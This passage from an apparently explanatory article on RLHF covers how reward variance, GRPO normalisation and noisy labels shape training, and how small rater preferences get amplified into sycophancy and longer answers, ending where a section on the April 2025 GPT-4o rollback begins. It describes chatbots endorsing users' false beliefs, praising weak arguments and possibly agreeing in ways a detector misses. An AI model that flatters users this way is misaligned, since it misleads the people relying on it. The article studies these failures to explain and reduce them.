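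Unlike accuracy, reward variance depends on how far apart the scores are for answers the policy is likely to write. A reward model may score a finished poem 10 points above a string of random letters, but this gap adds nothing to the variance if the policy never writes random letters. The same reward model can therefore have high variance for one policy and low variance for another.

Label noise can reduce the variance of reward scores without changing their ranking. Flipping 30% of labels at random shrinks the reward gap for a 90% preference, which lowers the variance to about an eleventh of its original value.

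### Why a small variance flattens the objective

Suppose the policy writes poem A with probability q = σ(θ), where θ is a single adjustable number. Apart from a constant, the average reward is qΔ, where Δ is the reward gap, and its slope with respect to θ is q(1 − q)Δ. At q = 0.5, the slope is 0.55 for a gap of 2.20 and 0.05 for a gap of 0.20. Gradient training changes θ in proportion to the slope, so with a gap one-tenth the size, training takes ten times as long to reach the same share of A.

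A real network has billions of adjustable numbers, but the gradient (the list of slopes for all of them) has a similar form:

gradient of the average reward = average of [r(x, y) − r̄(x)] ∇ log π(y | x)

The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes answer y more likely. If every likely answer scores close to the mean, the first factor is always small, and so is the whole average. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, who train language models on puzzles, games and mathematics, state the limit as

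size of the gradient ≤ C × √(reward variance)

where C depends on the policy. The objective is then nearly flat around the starting policy, because small changes to the network barely alter the average reward.

A gentle slope at the start doesn't by itself prove that learning will be slow, since the slope could steepen quickly. Razin's team rule this out by proving that when the variance is low, the objective's higher derivatives are small as well. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is therefore at least proportional to

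(average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3)

A thousandfold drop in variance thus raises the minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to the answers' true quality as well as to the reward model's scores. Training can take much longer than the minimum. In the example with two poems, a thousandfold drop in variance makes the gap about 32 times smaller, and training takes about 32 times as long.

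Lowering the KL coefficient β does not remove the flatness. If the reward gap and β both shrink to a tenth of their size, the optimal share of poem A stays the same, but the policy takes ten times as long to reach it at the same learning rate.

Razin and colleagues also prove that a reward model can rank all answers correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow, if it gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write. Another reward model could rank almost every pair wrongly but score one good answer far above the rest. The policy would quickly learn to write that answer, provided it already wrote it often enough for training to find it.

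The theory assumes infinitely small steps and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a sample of answers. The bound on training time applies to ordinary language models, but the comparison of accurate and inaccurate reward models applies only to a policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, whereas in a real network, learning to write one rhymed poem also changes the probability of other rhymed poems.

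### Accurate scores that taught slowly

Razin's team tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true reward.

The researchers used the Bradley-Terry loss to train five reward models on ArmoRM's choices between pairs of answers. The policy wrote the pairs for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of the prompts for the five models, respectively, and the rest came from existing answers in the UltraFeedback dataset. The researchers made a sixth reward model by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. They also trained a policy directly on ArmoRM's scores. They put all the rewards on the same scale before comparing the variances.

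| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM's scores, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM's own scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

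They then trained Pythia for six passes over the prompts with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. The true reward rose much more slowly with the squeezed scores than with the less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes, training on an imperfect reward model could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward.

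After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with the gain in true reward, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's own answers and −0.51 on UltraFeedback answers. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor of the gain in true reward, with a correlation of 0.94.

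The negative correlations come from a handful of reward models, including a perfectly accurate one that the researchers deliberately gave a low variance, so they don't mean that accuracy is harmful. Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rose together, so comparing those models can't separate the effects of the two.

The advantage of the imperfect reward models was also temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner than when the policy was trained on ArmoRM's own scores, and it could fall because of overoptimization. Models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's answers were especially prone to overoptimization. Accurate reward models also usually reached a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence. High variance is therefore most useful when engineers stop after a few passes, as they often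 do.

Razin's team also used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama policies. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, gave scores that varied most for every policy. Training with it raised its own scores the most, but this did not lead to higher true reward because the model was inaccurate. No reward model was best for every policy.

Gradient training learns slowly when reward scores are close, but best-of-N doesn't have this problem. It picks the highest-scoring response whether the lead is 0.001 or 1, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

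Multiplying every score by 10 would raise the variance a hundredfold, but it would also amplify any noise in the gradient estimate. Training makes that estimate from a few answers, so it may be mostly noise when the true gradient is tiny. In preliminary tests, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling didn't change the pattern of results. As a possible alternative, they suggest training the reward model with a larger margin between good and bad answers.

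### How GRPO rescales each group

GRPO multiplies the scores by a different factor for each prompt. The policy writes a group of G answers, and the reward model scores them. As Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write it, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = [r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)] / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's scores. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

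These two groups of four answers receive the same advantages:

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 1.5 |
| 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.01 | 1.0025 | 0.005 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 1.5 |

The standard deviations here use G − 1 in the denominator. Some versions use G instead, which changes the advantages to −0.58 and 1.73 but leaves them the same in both groups.

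Programs usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.0001, the highest advantage in the second group falls only from 1.50 to 1.47. If the fourth score were 1.0001 instead of 1.01, its advantage would still be as high as 0.5, and the group would produce no update only if all its scores were exactly equal.

With GRPO, low reward variance no longer makes the update small, because the advantages in each group have a standard deviation of about 1 unless all the scores are equal. If the scores are correct, this solves the problem of the flat objective. But a gap of 0.01 in a Bradley-Terry reward model means that 50.25% of raters would prefer the higher-scoring answer, and it would take about 160,000 independent labels to put that share two standard errors from 50%. The gap could easily be an error, and GRPO would still give it a full-sized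 update.

The division also discards most of the information in the size of a reward gap. Suppose the policy can write only poem A or poem B, and A scores higher. The standard deviation of any group containing both poems is proportional to the reward gap, so dividing by it cancels the gap. With groups of eight answers, a KL coefficient of 1 and a reference model that writes both poems equally often, the average push toward A balances the KL penalty when the policy writes A about 91% of the time, whether the gap is 2.20, 0.20 or 0.02. Without the division, the policy would write A 90%, 55% or 50.5% of the time, respectively, matching how often raters prefer A.

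Real answers differ in many ways at once, so a slight preference for rhyme would account for only part of a group's spread and have a weaker effect than in this example. GRPO also preserves the relative sizes of score gaps within a group, but not between prompts. If a reward model trained on graded labels scores two recipes far apart and two poems close together, GRPO will still train on both prompts with advantages of about the same size.

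### When most of the spread is error

Li, Zhang and colleagues treat each score as the answer's true quality plus an error, so the variance of a group's scores is approximately the variance of true quality plus the variance of the errors. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the square root of that total variance. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true quality of the answers to a prompt has a standard deviation of 1, errors account for about 1% of the variance in the scores. If the answers are nearly equal in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.05, errors account for 80%. GRPO gives both groups advantages with a standard deviation of 1. If it only subtracted the mean, the nearly tied group's advantages would be about a ninth as large as the other group's.

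Errors that favour the same kind of answer on every prompt don't average out over many updates. If the reward model adds 0.01 to longer answers, that bonus hardly matters on prompts where the answers vary widely in quality. On prompts where the answers score almost the same, it may decide the ranking, and after the division it pushes the policy toward longer answers as strongly as a real difference in quality would.

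The researchers tested the division by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without it, using 10,000 real user prompts, eight answers per prompt and a Bradley-Terry reward model. They mainly studied a method called Darling, which multiplies the quality score by a measure of how much an answer differs in meaning from the others in its group. They also tried the quality score alone and a version that measured differences in wording. In the table, the two win rates come from a language model judge, and the last column counts answers to the same prompt that differ in meaning.

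| Reward | AlpacaEval, with → without division | Arena-Hard creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 48.7% → 52.6% | 61.1% → 68.1% | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × difference in wording | 48.5% → 53.8% | 65.3% → 71.9% | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × difference in meaning (Darling) | 51.6% → 55.2% | 69.7% → 68.8% | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Eight of these nine scores improved without the division. The exception was a 0.9-point drop on Arena-Hard, well within that test's margin of error of about 3 or 4 points. On mathematics problems, where a program gave a reliable score of 1 or 0, the division made little difference.

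The pattern is consistent with the division amplifying errors, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. Removing the division also changes the average size of the rewards relative to the KL penalty, which changes how far the policy can move. A comparison that adjusted β or the learning rate for each version would show how much of the gain came from reducing noise.

### Errors in right-or-wrong rewards

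El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, study noise in rewards of 0 or 1. They assume that a wrong answer receives a 1 with probability ρ⁺ and a right answer receives a 0 with probability ρ⁻. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, this noise multiplies the average gradient by

1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

which is the same factor by which random flips shrink a preference share's distance from 50%. With GRPO's division, the factor becomes

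(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × σ/σ̃

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and σ̃ is that of the noisy ones. When both error rates are 30% and the policy solves half the problems, the factor is 0.40 with or without the division. When the policy solves only 5% of them, the factor with the division falls to 0.19. Almost all the true rewards are then 0, so most of the observed spread comes from errors, and GRPO divides the small true signal by that larger spread.

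Errors can also create an update where none should occur. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, accurate rewards would all be 0 and the policy wouldn't change. But if each wrong answer has a 30% chance of getting a 1, 94% of such groups contain both 0s and 1s, and GRPO reinforces the wrong answers that got a 1.

Subtracting ρ⁺ from each reward and dividing the result by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ makes the rewards correct on average. GRPO cancels this correction, because subtracting the mean undoes the subtraction and dividing by the standard deviation undoes the division. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also estimate the standard deviation of the true rewards and divide by that instead.

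The researchers tested both versions on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using a policy with 0.6 billion parameters. Two existing reward models graded the answers, and the researchers estimated each reward model's error rates from problems with known solutions.

| Reward model | No correction | Corrected rewards only | Corrected rewards and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
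| AceMath-7B | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

By the paper's own argument, GRPO cancels the effect of correcting the rewards alone, so the first two columns should match. The paper takes the drop from 76.5% to 72.8% as evidence that this correction is harmful, but run-to-run variation is a more likely explanation. The 3.7-point drop is larger than either gain from the full correction.

The evidence is stronger for Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division. With simulated error rates of 30% and 40%, the same small policy reached 62.2% without correction and 68.3% with it, compared with 74.3% for clean rewards. The correction amounts to multiplying every reward by the same number, about 3.3 at these error rates. This restores the balance between the reward and the KL penalty but doesn't show which answers received the wrong reward. Lowering β would also restore that balance.

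The theory also assumes that errors are random and independent, but a fitted reward model repeats its errors. If the model always rewards a certain wrong argument, neither correction would stop the policy from learning to make that argument.

### One responder out of many

Noise can also come from training on one person's opinion at a time. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined a film recommendation system in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*. Its training data come from Reddit, where an average of 5.3 people answer each request and only one of them names each of 88% of the suggested titles. Rank-GRPO, the existing training method, picks one responder and rewards a generated list of films only for the titles this person named. A good list can therefore score high or low depending on which responder the method picks.

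For a 2-billion-parameter model, the choice of responder accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. In 55% of the comparisons, every list in the group received the same score, so the policy had nothing to learn from. Counting the titles from all the responders reduced that share to 12%. The noise came from using one person's choice in place of all the responders' choices, as it does when raters split 55 to 45 over a poem, and none of the responders had made a mistake.

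The researchers' method, ReMaRk, rewards a title if any responder named it. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, it needed only 25% to 53% as many steps to match the score that the old method reached after 2,000. Once both methods stopped improving, ReMaRk was never significantly worse, but its advantage was usually small. The share of suggested titles that the model recovered was 0.14 points higher with ReMaRk for the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.08 points higher for the 9-billion-parameter model, both within the margin of error. This suggests that the noise mostly slowed learning rather than causing the models to learn the wrong preferences.

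An alternative is to reward each title by the share of responders who named it, but GRPO can distort these shares. Suppose 40 people answer a request, and only one list in the group contains a title that any of them suggested. The reward is 1/40 if one person named the title and 1 if all 40 did, but the advantage is the same in both cases after GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. One model diverged after about 850 steps of training on shares, although another trained successfully on them once the researchers controlled the length of its lists.

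Rewards of 0 or 1 limit this distortion. In a group of eight with at least one 0 and one 1, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by it can't enlarge the reward differences in one group much more than in another. The standard deviation of continuous reward model scores has no such lower limit.

### Reasons to keep the division

Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards gives more weight to hard problems. If k of G answers are correct, the size of GRPO's update is proportional to that standard deviation, √[k(G − k)]/G. Without the division, it is proportional to its square. A group of eight with one correct answer therefore gets an update 66% as large as a group of eight with four correct answers, compared with 44% without the division. In a simulation with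 6,000 artificial problems, GRPO improved the policy on the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, stalled on them.

The single correct answer in such a group may be the policy's first success on a difficult problem, and a strong update is useful if the checker is reliable. In a comparison by Wang, Gui and colleagues, GRPO reached a success rate of 70.9% on FrozenLake, a navigation game with rewards of 0 or 1, while Dr. GRPO reached 23.2%. On three other tasks, the two algorithms differed by less than a point. Dr. GRPO can also treat answer length differently, so the division may not explain the whole difference on FrozenLake.

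The division also helps when scores for different prompts aren't on comparable scales. Suppose raters use a grading scale differently for poems and recipes, so the reward model learns a gap of 5 between two poems and a gap of 0.5 between two recipes that differ just as much in quality. The division gives both kinds of prompt similar influence. It also means engineers don't have to retune the learning rate whenever they change reward models.

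These benefits depend on the scores being reliable within each prompt. If the reward model separates good recipes from bad ones by 0.5 with an error of 0.01, the division enlarges a real difference. If the error is also 0.5, the division enlarges mostly noise. Engineers could estimate the error from how much an ensemble of reward models disagrees, but this would miss any mistakes the models share.

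### Scaling by batch and filtering by variance

Algorithms can subtract each group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts. If two groups in a batch have scores of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.01, the first then produces an update 100 times as strong as the second. Batch scaling still adjusts for the reward model's overall scale, but not for differences in scale between prompts, and it doesn't always perform better. In the film experiments, Li, Jiang and colleagues found that scaling by group worked better for their 2-billion-parameter model, both with 0-or-1 rewards and with shares.

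Adding a larger constant to each group's standard deviation would be a compromise. With a constant of 0.1 instead of 0.0001, the highest advantage would be 1.25 in the first group and 0.07 in the second. The constant should be about as large as the reward model's typical error, so that a group receives a strong update only if its scores differ by more than that error.

Other methods leave out prompts whose answers receive rewards that vary little. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every answer receives the same reward. On a large set of mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that this happens in 44% of groups of eight. Discarding these groups saves computation, but DAPO would still keep a group with scores of 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01.

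*RAGEN-2* goes further, ranking prompts by reward variance and training only on those with the highest. To support this, the researchers sorted prompts into six groups by variance and measured the gradient in each. The part from the reward grew from the lowest group to the highest, while the part from the KL penalty and a similar term that encourages variety stayed the same. On low-variance prompts, those terms push the policy in a direction unrelated to the task. The researchers link this to a failure in which a model's reasoning looks varied but hardly depends on the question.

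They then trained four policies on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, each on a different quarter of the prompts. The policies trained on the two quarters with the highest variance solved 21.1% and 19.5% of the puzzles, and the other two solved 10.7% and 11.0%. With GRPO, filtering raised success on Sokoban from 12.1% to 21.1% but lowered it on FrozenLake from 70.9% to 67.9%.

Variance is an imperfect guide to how informative a prompt is, as the game FrozenLake shows. The ice is slippery, so the same move can succeed once and fail the next time, and rewards vary even when the policy's choices are equally good. When Wang, Gui and colleagues made the game more random, filtering kept its advantage up to 50% randomness and lost it at 80% and above. A noisy reward model could cause the same problem, since large errors would make a prompt look informative. The researchers recommend first checking how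 much the variance differs between prompts. When it is nearly the same across prompts, as on FrozenLake with GRPO, the filter discards useful data almost at random.

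## Raters who slightly prefer agreement

A chatbot is sycophantic when it endorses a user's mistake, for example by confirming a wrong calculation or praising a weak argument. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update over this behaviour in April 2025. Unlike random label noise, raters' slight preference for agreement can make the worse answer score higher whenever the user is wrong, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to agree more often.

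### What raters rewarded

The first detailed evidence came from existing preference data. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 qualities, such as truthfulness, writing quality and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each quality raised an answer's chance of being preferred when the other qualities were equal.

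The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single quality changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, although an authoritative tone sometimes mattered more. Raters also favored truthfulness, so an answer that endorsed a user's false belief gained from agreeing but lost from being untrue.

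A 56% preference for agreement is enough to change a policy's behaviour. It corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24 between answers that agree and answers that don't. If the reference model agreed half the time and nothing else distinguished the answers, the optimal policy at a KL coefficient of 0.1 would agree 92% of the time.

However, users are often right, so agreement is often the right response. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took this into account in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study of three datasets: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers; and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to grade how strongly each answer agreed with it.

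| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of this preference was appropriate. For valid factual claims by users, the difference was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, 23.4 in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter users.

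Even the small differences could matter after training. If each tie counts as half a vote, a difference of 3.4 points amounts to a 51.7% preference for agreement. At a KL coefficient of 0.1, that would raise the optimal policy's share of agreeing answers from 50% to 66%. The 23.4-point difference would raise it to 99%. The researchers also acknowledge that a reward model might learn to reward agreement with valid claims and then reward agreement with invalid ones too.

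### How optimization changes the rate of agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia work out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* when a reward model makes a policy more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Because the optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a weight of exp(r/β), before rescaling,

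change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

Z is the average weight, and Cov is the covariance across the reference model's answers, which is positive when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights. If the reference model agrees with probability q, the right-hand side equals

q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average weight of the agreeing answers and m₀ that of the correcting ones.

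Under weak optimization, when β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The change is then approximately

q(1 − q) × (mean score of agreeing answers − mean score of correcting answers) / β

Agreement with false beliefs therefore rises when agreeing answers score higher on average.

Suppose the reference model endorses a false belief 30% of the time, and 53% of raters prefer any agreeing answer to any correction. The reward gap between agreeing and correcting is then 0.12. The optimal policy endorses the belief 33% of the time at β = 1, 59% at β = 0.1 and 83% at β = 0.05.

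The factor q(1 − q) is close to zero when the reference model almost always corrects the user. Shapira's team write that this effectively eliminates the amplification, but it does so only if β is large enough. If the reference model agrees with the user once in 1,000 answers, the formula gives an agreement rate of 0.3% at β = 0.1 and 99% at β = 0.01 for the same gap.

Best-of-N can amplify agreement even more easily because the size of the gap doesn't affect which answer is selected. The paper's formula for best-of-N replaces the exponential weight with one based on each answer's rank. If every agreeing answer outscores every correction by just 0.01, and the reference model agrees 30% of the time, the best of 10 answers agrees with the user 97% of the time.

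### Why a majority preference is not enough

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one show the reward model which kind raters prefer. Shapira's team summarize these mixed pairs with a single number:

mixed-pair bias = average of log [p / (1 − p)]

Here p is the chance that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, and the average runs over mixed pairs drawn from the reference model. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and labels are unlimited, the mixed-pair bias equals the difference between the mean scores of agreeing and correcting answers.

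Raters can choose agreement in most comparisons even when the average log-odds of preferring it are negative. Suppose a user believes that celery juice cures an autoimmune disease. Nine in ten agreeing answers offer mild encouragement, and 60% of raters prefer these to a correction. The tenth tells the user to stop taking medication, and only 1% of raters prefer it to a correction. Raters then choose the agreeing answer over the correction 54% of the time. But the log-odds are 0.41 for the mild answers and −4.60 for the dangerous one, so the average is −0.09. Under very weak optimization, the policy therefore agrees slightly less often than before.

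Stronger optimization removes this protection, because the policy can stop giving the dangerous answer and keep the mild ones. If the reference model agrees half the time, the formula with exponential weights gives 98% agreement at β = 0.1, nearly all of it mild encouragement. The comparison of average scores is therefore unreliable at the values of β that engineers normally use. It can also err in the other direction, as in the paper's example where a few corrections with very high scores reverse the rise in agreement once optimization is strong enough.

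Mixed-pair bias can also differ from the difference in mean scores when the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit the raters. In an example with four answers, the researchers get a mixed-pair bias of 0.316, but the fitted reward model scores agreement 0.066 points lower on average. They prove that the reward model must score agreement higher on average if the bias is large enough compared with the model's errors. For example, suppose every true and predicted preference in the mixed pairs lies between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average. The bias must then exceed 0.22 for the guarantee to hold, and a uniform 55% preference for agreement gives only 0.20.

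### Testing reward models on mistaken users

Shapira's team measured how often reward models favour agreement, using questions from a sycophancy benchmark that Sharma's team built. In some prompts, the user adds a wrong guess ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"). In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks if it is sure. For each prompt, Shapira's team generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. Public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored all 128 answers.

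Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly larger when users challenged an answer than when they offered a guess. It was similar for reward models with 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, so increasing model size within this range did not meaningfully reduce it.

The researchers then tested whether this tilt predicted behaviour. They used best-of-N with a different language model and counted how often the selected answer agreed with the user. As N grew, agreement rose on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher on average and fell on the others. The same language model was also more sycophantic after training with PPO than before it. This comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers used an existing public model instead of training a policy on the rewards they had measured.

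Some of the tilt may reflect style, because an instruction to support the user probably also produces warmer and more confident answers, and Shapira's team did not control for tone or length. Some benchmark prompts also don't contain a false belief. In one, the user asks the chatbot for its favourite colour and suggests blue.

Sharma and colleagues had earlier found mixed effects with the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 answers made the policy less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a wrong attribution of a poem, but both improvements were larger when the researchers began the conversation being scored with a request for truthfulness. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the policy increasingly repeated wrong attributions and adjusted its feedback on arguments to whether the user liked them. These results fit the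 covariance theorem, since the same reward model can favour agreement on one kind of prompt and correction on another. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so preference labels were not its only source.

### A penalty that prevents the increase

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a correction that leaves the labels alone. When the user's belief is false, training subtracts a penalty λ from the score of every agreeing answer:

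λ = β log (m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, the penalty is zero. Otherwise, the penalty makes the optimal policy agree exactly as often as the reference model. Among policies that agree no more often than the reference model, this policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum. In the celery example at β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.39, even though agreeing answers already score slightly lower on average.

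Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers also derive a single penalty that stops agreement from rising on average. They do not train a policy with either version, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

Applying the penalty requires a program that can detect agreement and identify when the user is wrong. Agreement can be implicit, as when an answer mentions only the evidence on the user's side. A policy trained against an imperfect detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The penalty also doesn't remove sycophancy that the reference model already has. The theory assumes unlimited preference data and a policy that reaches the exact optimum, and the researchers acknowledge that real training could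 behave differently.

They see their results as support for using feedback from explicit rules or AI systems instead of human raters. But automated judges can favour agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a language-model judge reward sycophancy. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on grading instructions that either emphasized or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher with the emphasizing instructions. When the researchers picked values at random, emphasizing them sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

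### Longer answers

According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), earlier studies found that raters also tend to choose longer answers, and that RLHF dramatically amplifies a slight skew in the data.

A policy can always write more, so a small preference for length can have a large effect. Suppose 52% of raters prefer the longer of two equally good answers when it is twice as long, which makes each doubling of length worth 0.08 points. Suppose also that the logarithm of the reference model's answer length is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one doubling. The optimal policy's typical answer is then 1.7 times as long as the reference model's at β = 0.1, and three times as long at β = 0.05.

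Correcting length bias is difficult because people sometimes want more detail. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that thorough explanations often deserve higher ratings and that some users ask for long answers, so a reward model that ignored length could also be wrong. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes experiments by Bu and colleagues (2025) with two methods that weakened the link between length and reward. Both methods lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

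*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a related problem with reward models already trained to have no length bias. A further correction changed the scores of long answers by up to 20%, and the rank correlation between length and score rose from 0.369 to 0.441. The paper describes the correction as slightly reducing an earlier overcorrection for long answers, so the higher correlation isn't necessarily a failure. Engineers can't tell which correlation is closer to the right one without knowing how much length people want.

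### Raters under strain

Raters' working conditions could also bias their preferences. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that raters who work for long periods under stress, or with distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Unlike the random errors of ordinary fatigue, this bias would favour one kind of answer.

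In their model, a share f of labels comes from raters in the altered state, whose chance of preferring the comforting answer is higher by δ. The recorded preference is then

p₀ + fδ

where p₀ is the preference without strain. If strain affects 20% of labels and shifts those by 15 points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. This creates a reward gap of 0.12, and at β = 0.1 it makes the odds of a comforting answer 3.3 times as high.

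The arithmetic follows from the standard theory, but nobody has measured its inputs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the 20% and the 15 points for illustration. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk found little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. It is also unknown whether strain changes these preferences in the proposed direction.

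If the hypothesis is right, a rater's preference for validating answers should grow with exposure to distressing content, but testing this requires records that companies keep private. Models trained on the affected labels should also be unusually validating in reply to messages about crisis or loss, but not in reply to neutral questions. Outsiders can test this second prediction, but a positive result wouldn't prove that strained raters were the cause, because a company might have made its model comforting on purpose.

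### More labels of the same kind

Collecting more labels reduces random error but leaves a shared bias in place. Suppose unbiased raters would split evenly between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user, but a shared bias raises the preference for agreement to 53%. The table shows the range within two standard errors of 53%. For each end of that range, it also shows how often the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would agree if the reference model agreed half the time.

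| Independent labels | Recorded preference for agreement | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43% to 63% | 6% to 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 49.8% to 56.2% | 48% to 92% |
| 10,000 | 52% to 54% | 69% to 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 52.9% to 53.1% | 76% to 78% |

The bias might not show up in 100 labels, but a reward model trained on a million learns it almost exactly, and the policy then agrees with the user about 77% of the time instead of 50%.

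Raters who share working conditions may make similar errors, so their labels provide less independent evidence. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels are as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the recorded preference less precise but doesn't change the 3-point bias.

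Asking several people to compare the same two answers can help if most of them prefer the one that corrects a misconception to the one that defends it. Sharma and colleagues suggest this after an experiment with 266 common misconceptions. Five crowdworkers compared each persuasive defence of a misconception with an answer that explained why it was wrong. They usually preferred the explanation, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. If 40% of raters would choose the sycophantic answer, the majority of five chooses it 32% of the time. But if 53% would choose it, the majority does so 56% of the time, so voting makes the bias worse.

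Correcting a bias that raters share requires different labels. Shapira's team suspect that raters are most biased when they judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves, as Llama 2's annotators did, because a rater who shares the misconception in the prompt will tend to prefer the answer that confirms it. Having someone else judge the answers might reduce this bias, but the team didn't test this.

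Engineers can also construct pairs in which the biased answer loses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a method that starts with pairs where neither answer shows a given bias. A language model then rewrites the rejected answer to add that bias, for example by making the answer more agreeable. If the rewrite doesn't improve the answer, the original label still holds, and the new pair gives the reward model evidence against rewarding agreement for its own sake. Engineers have to identify a bias before building such pairs.

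## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and thumbs-up feedback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later because the updated model was too agreeable. Its training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI thinks probably contributed to the problem. Meta has published a test of a similar reward, and other researchers have trained models on simulated clicks.

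### The release and the rollback

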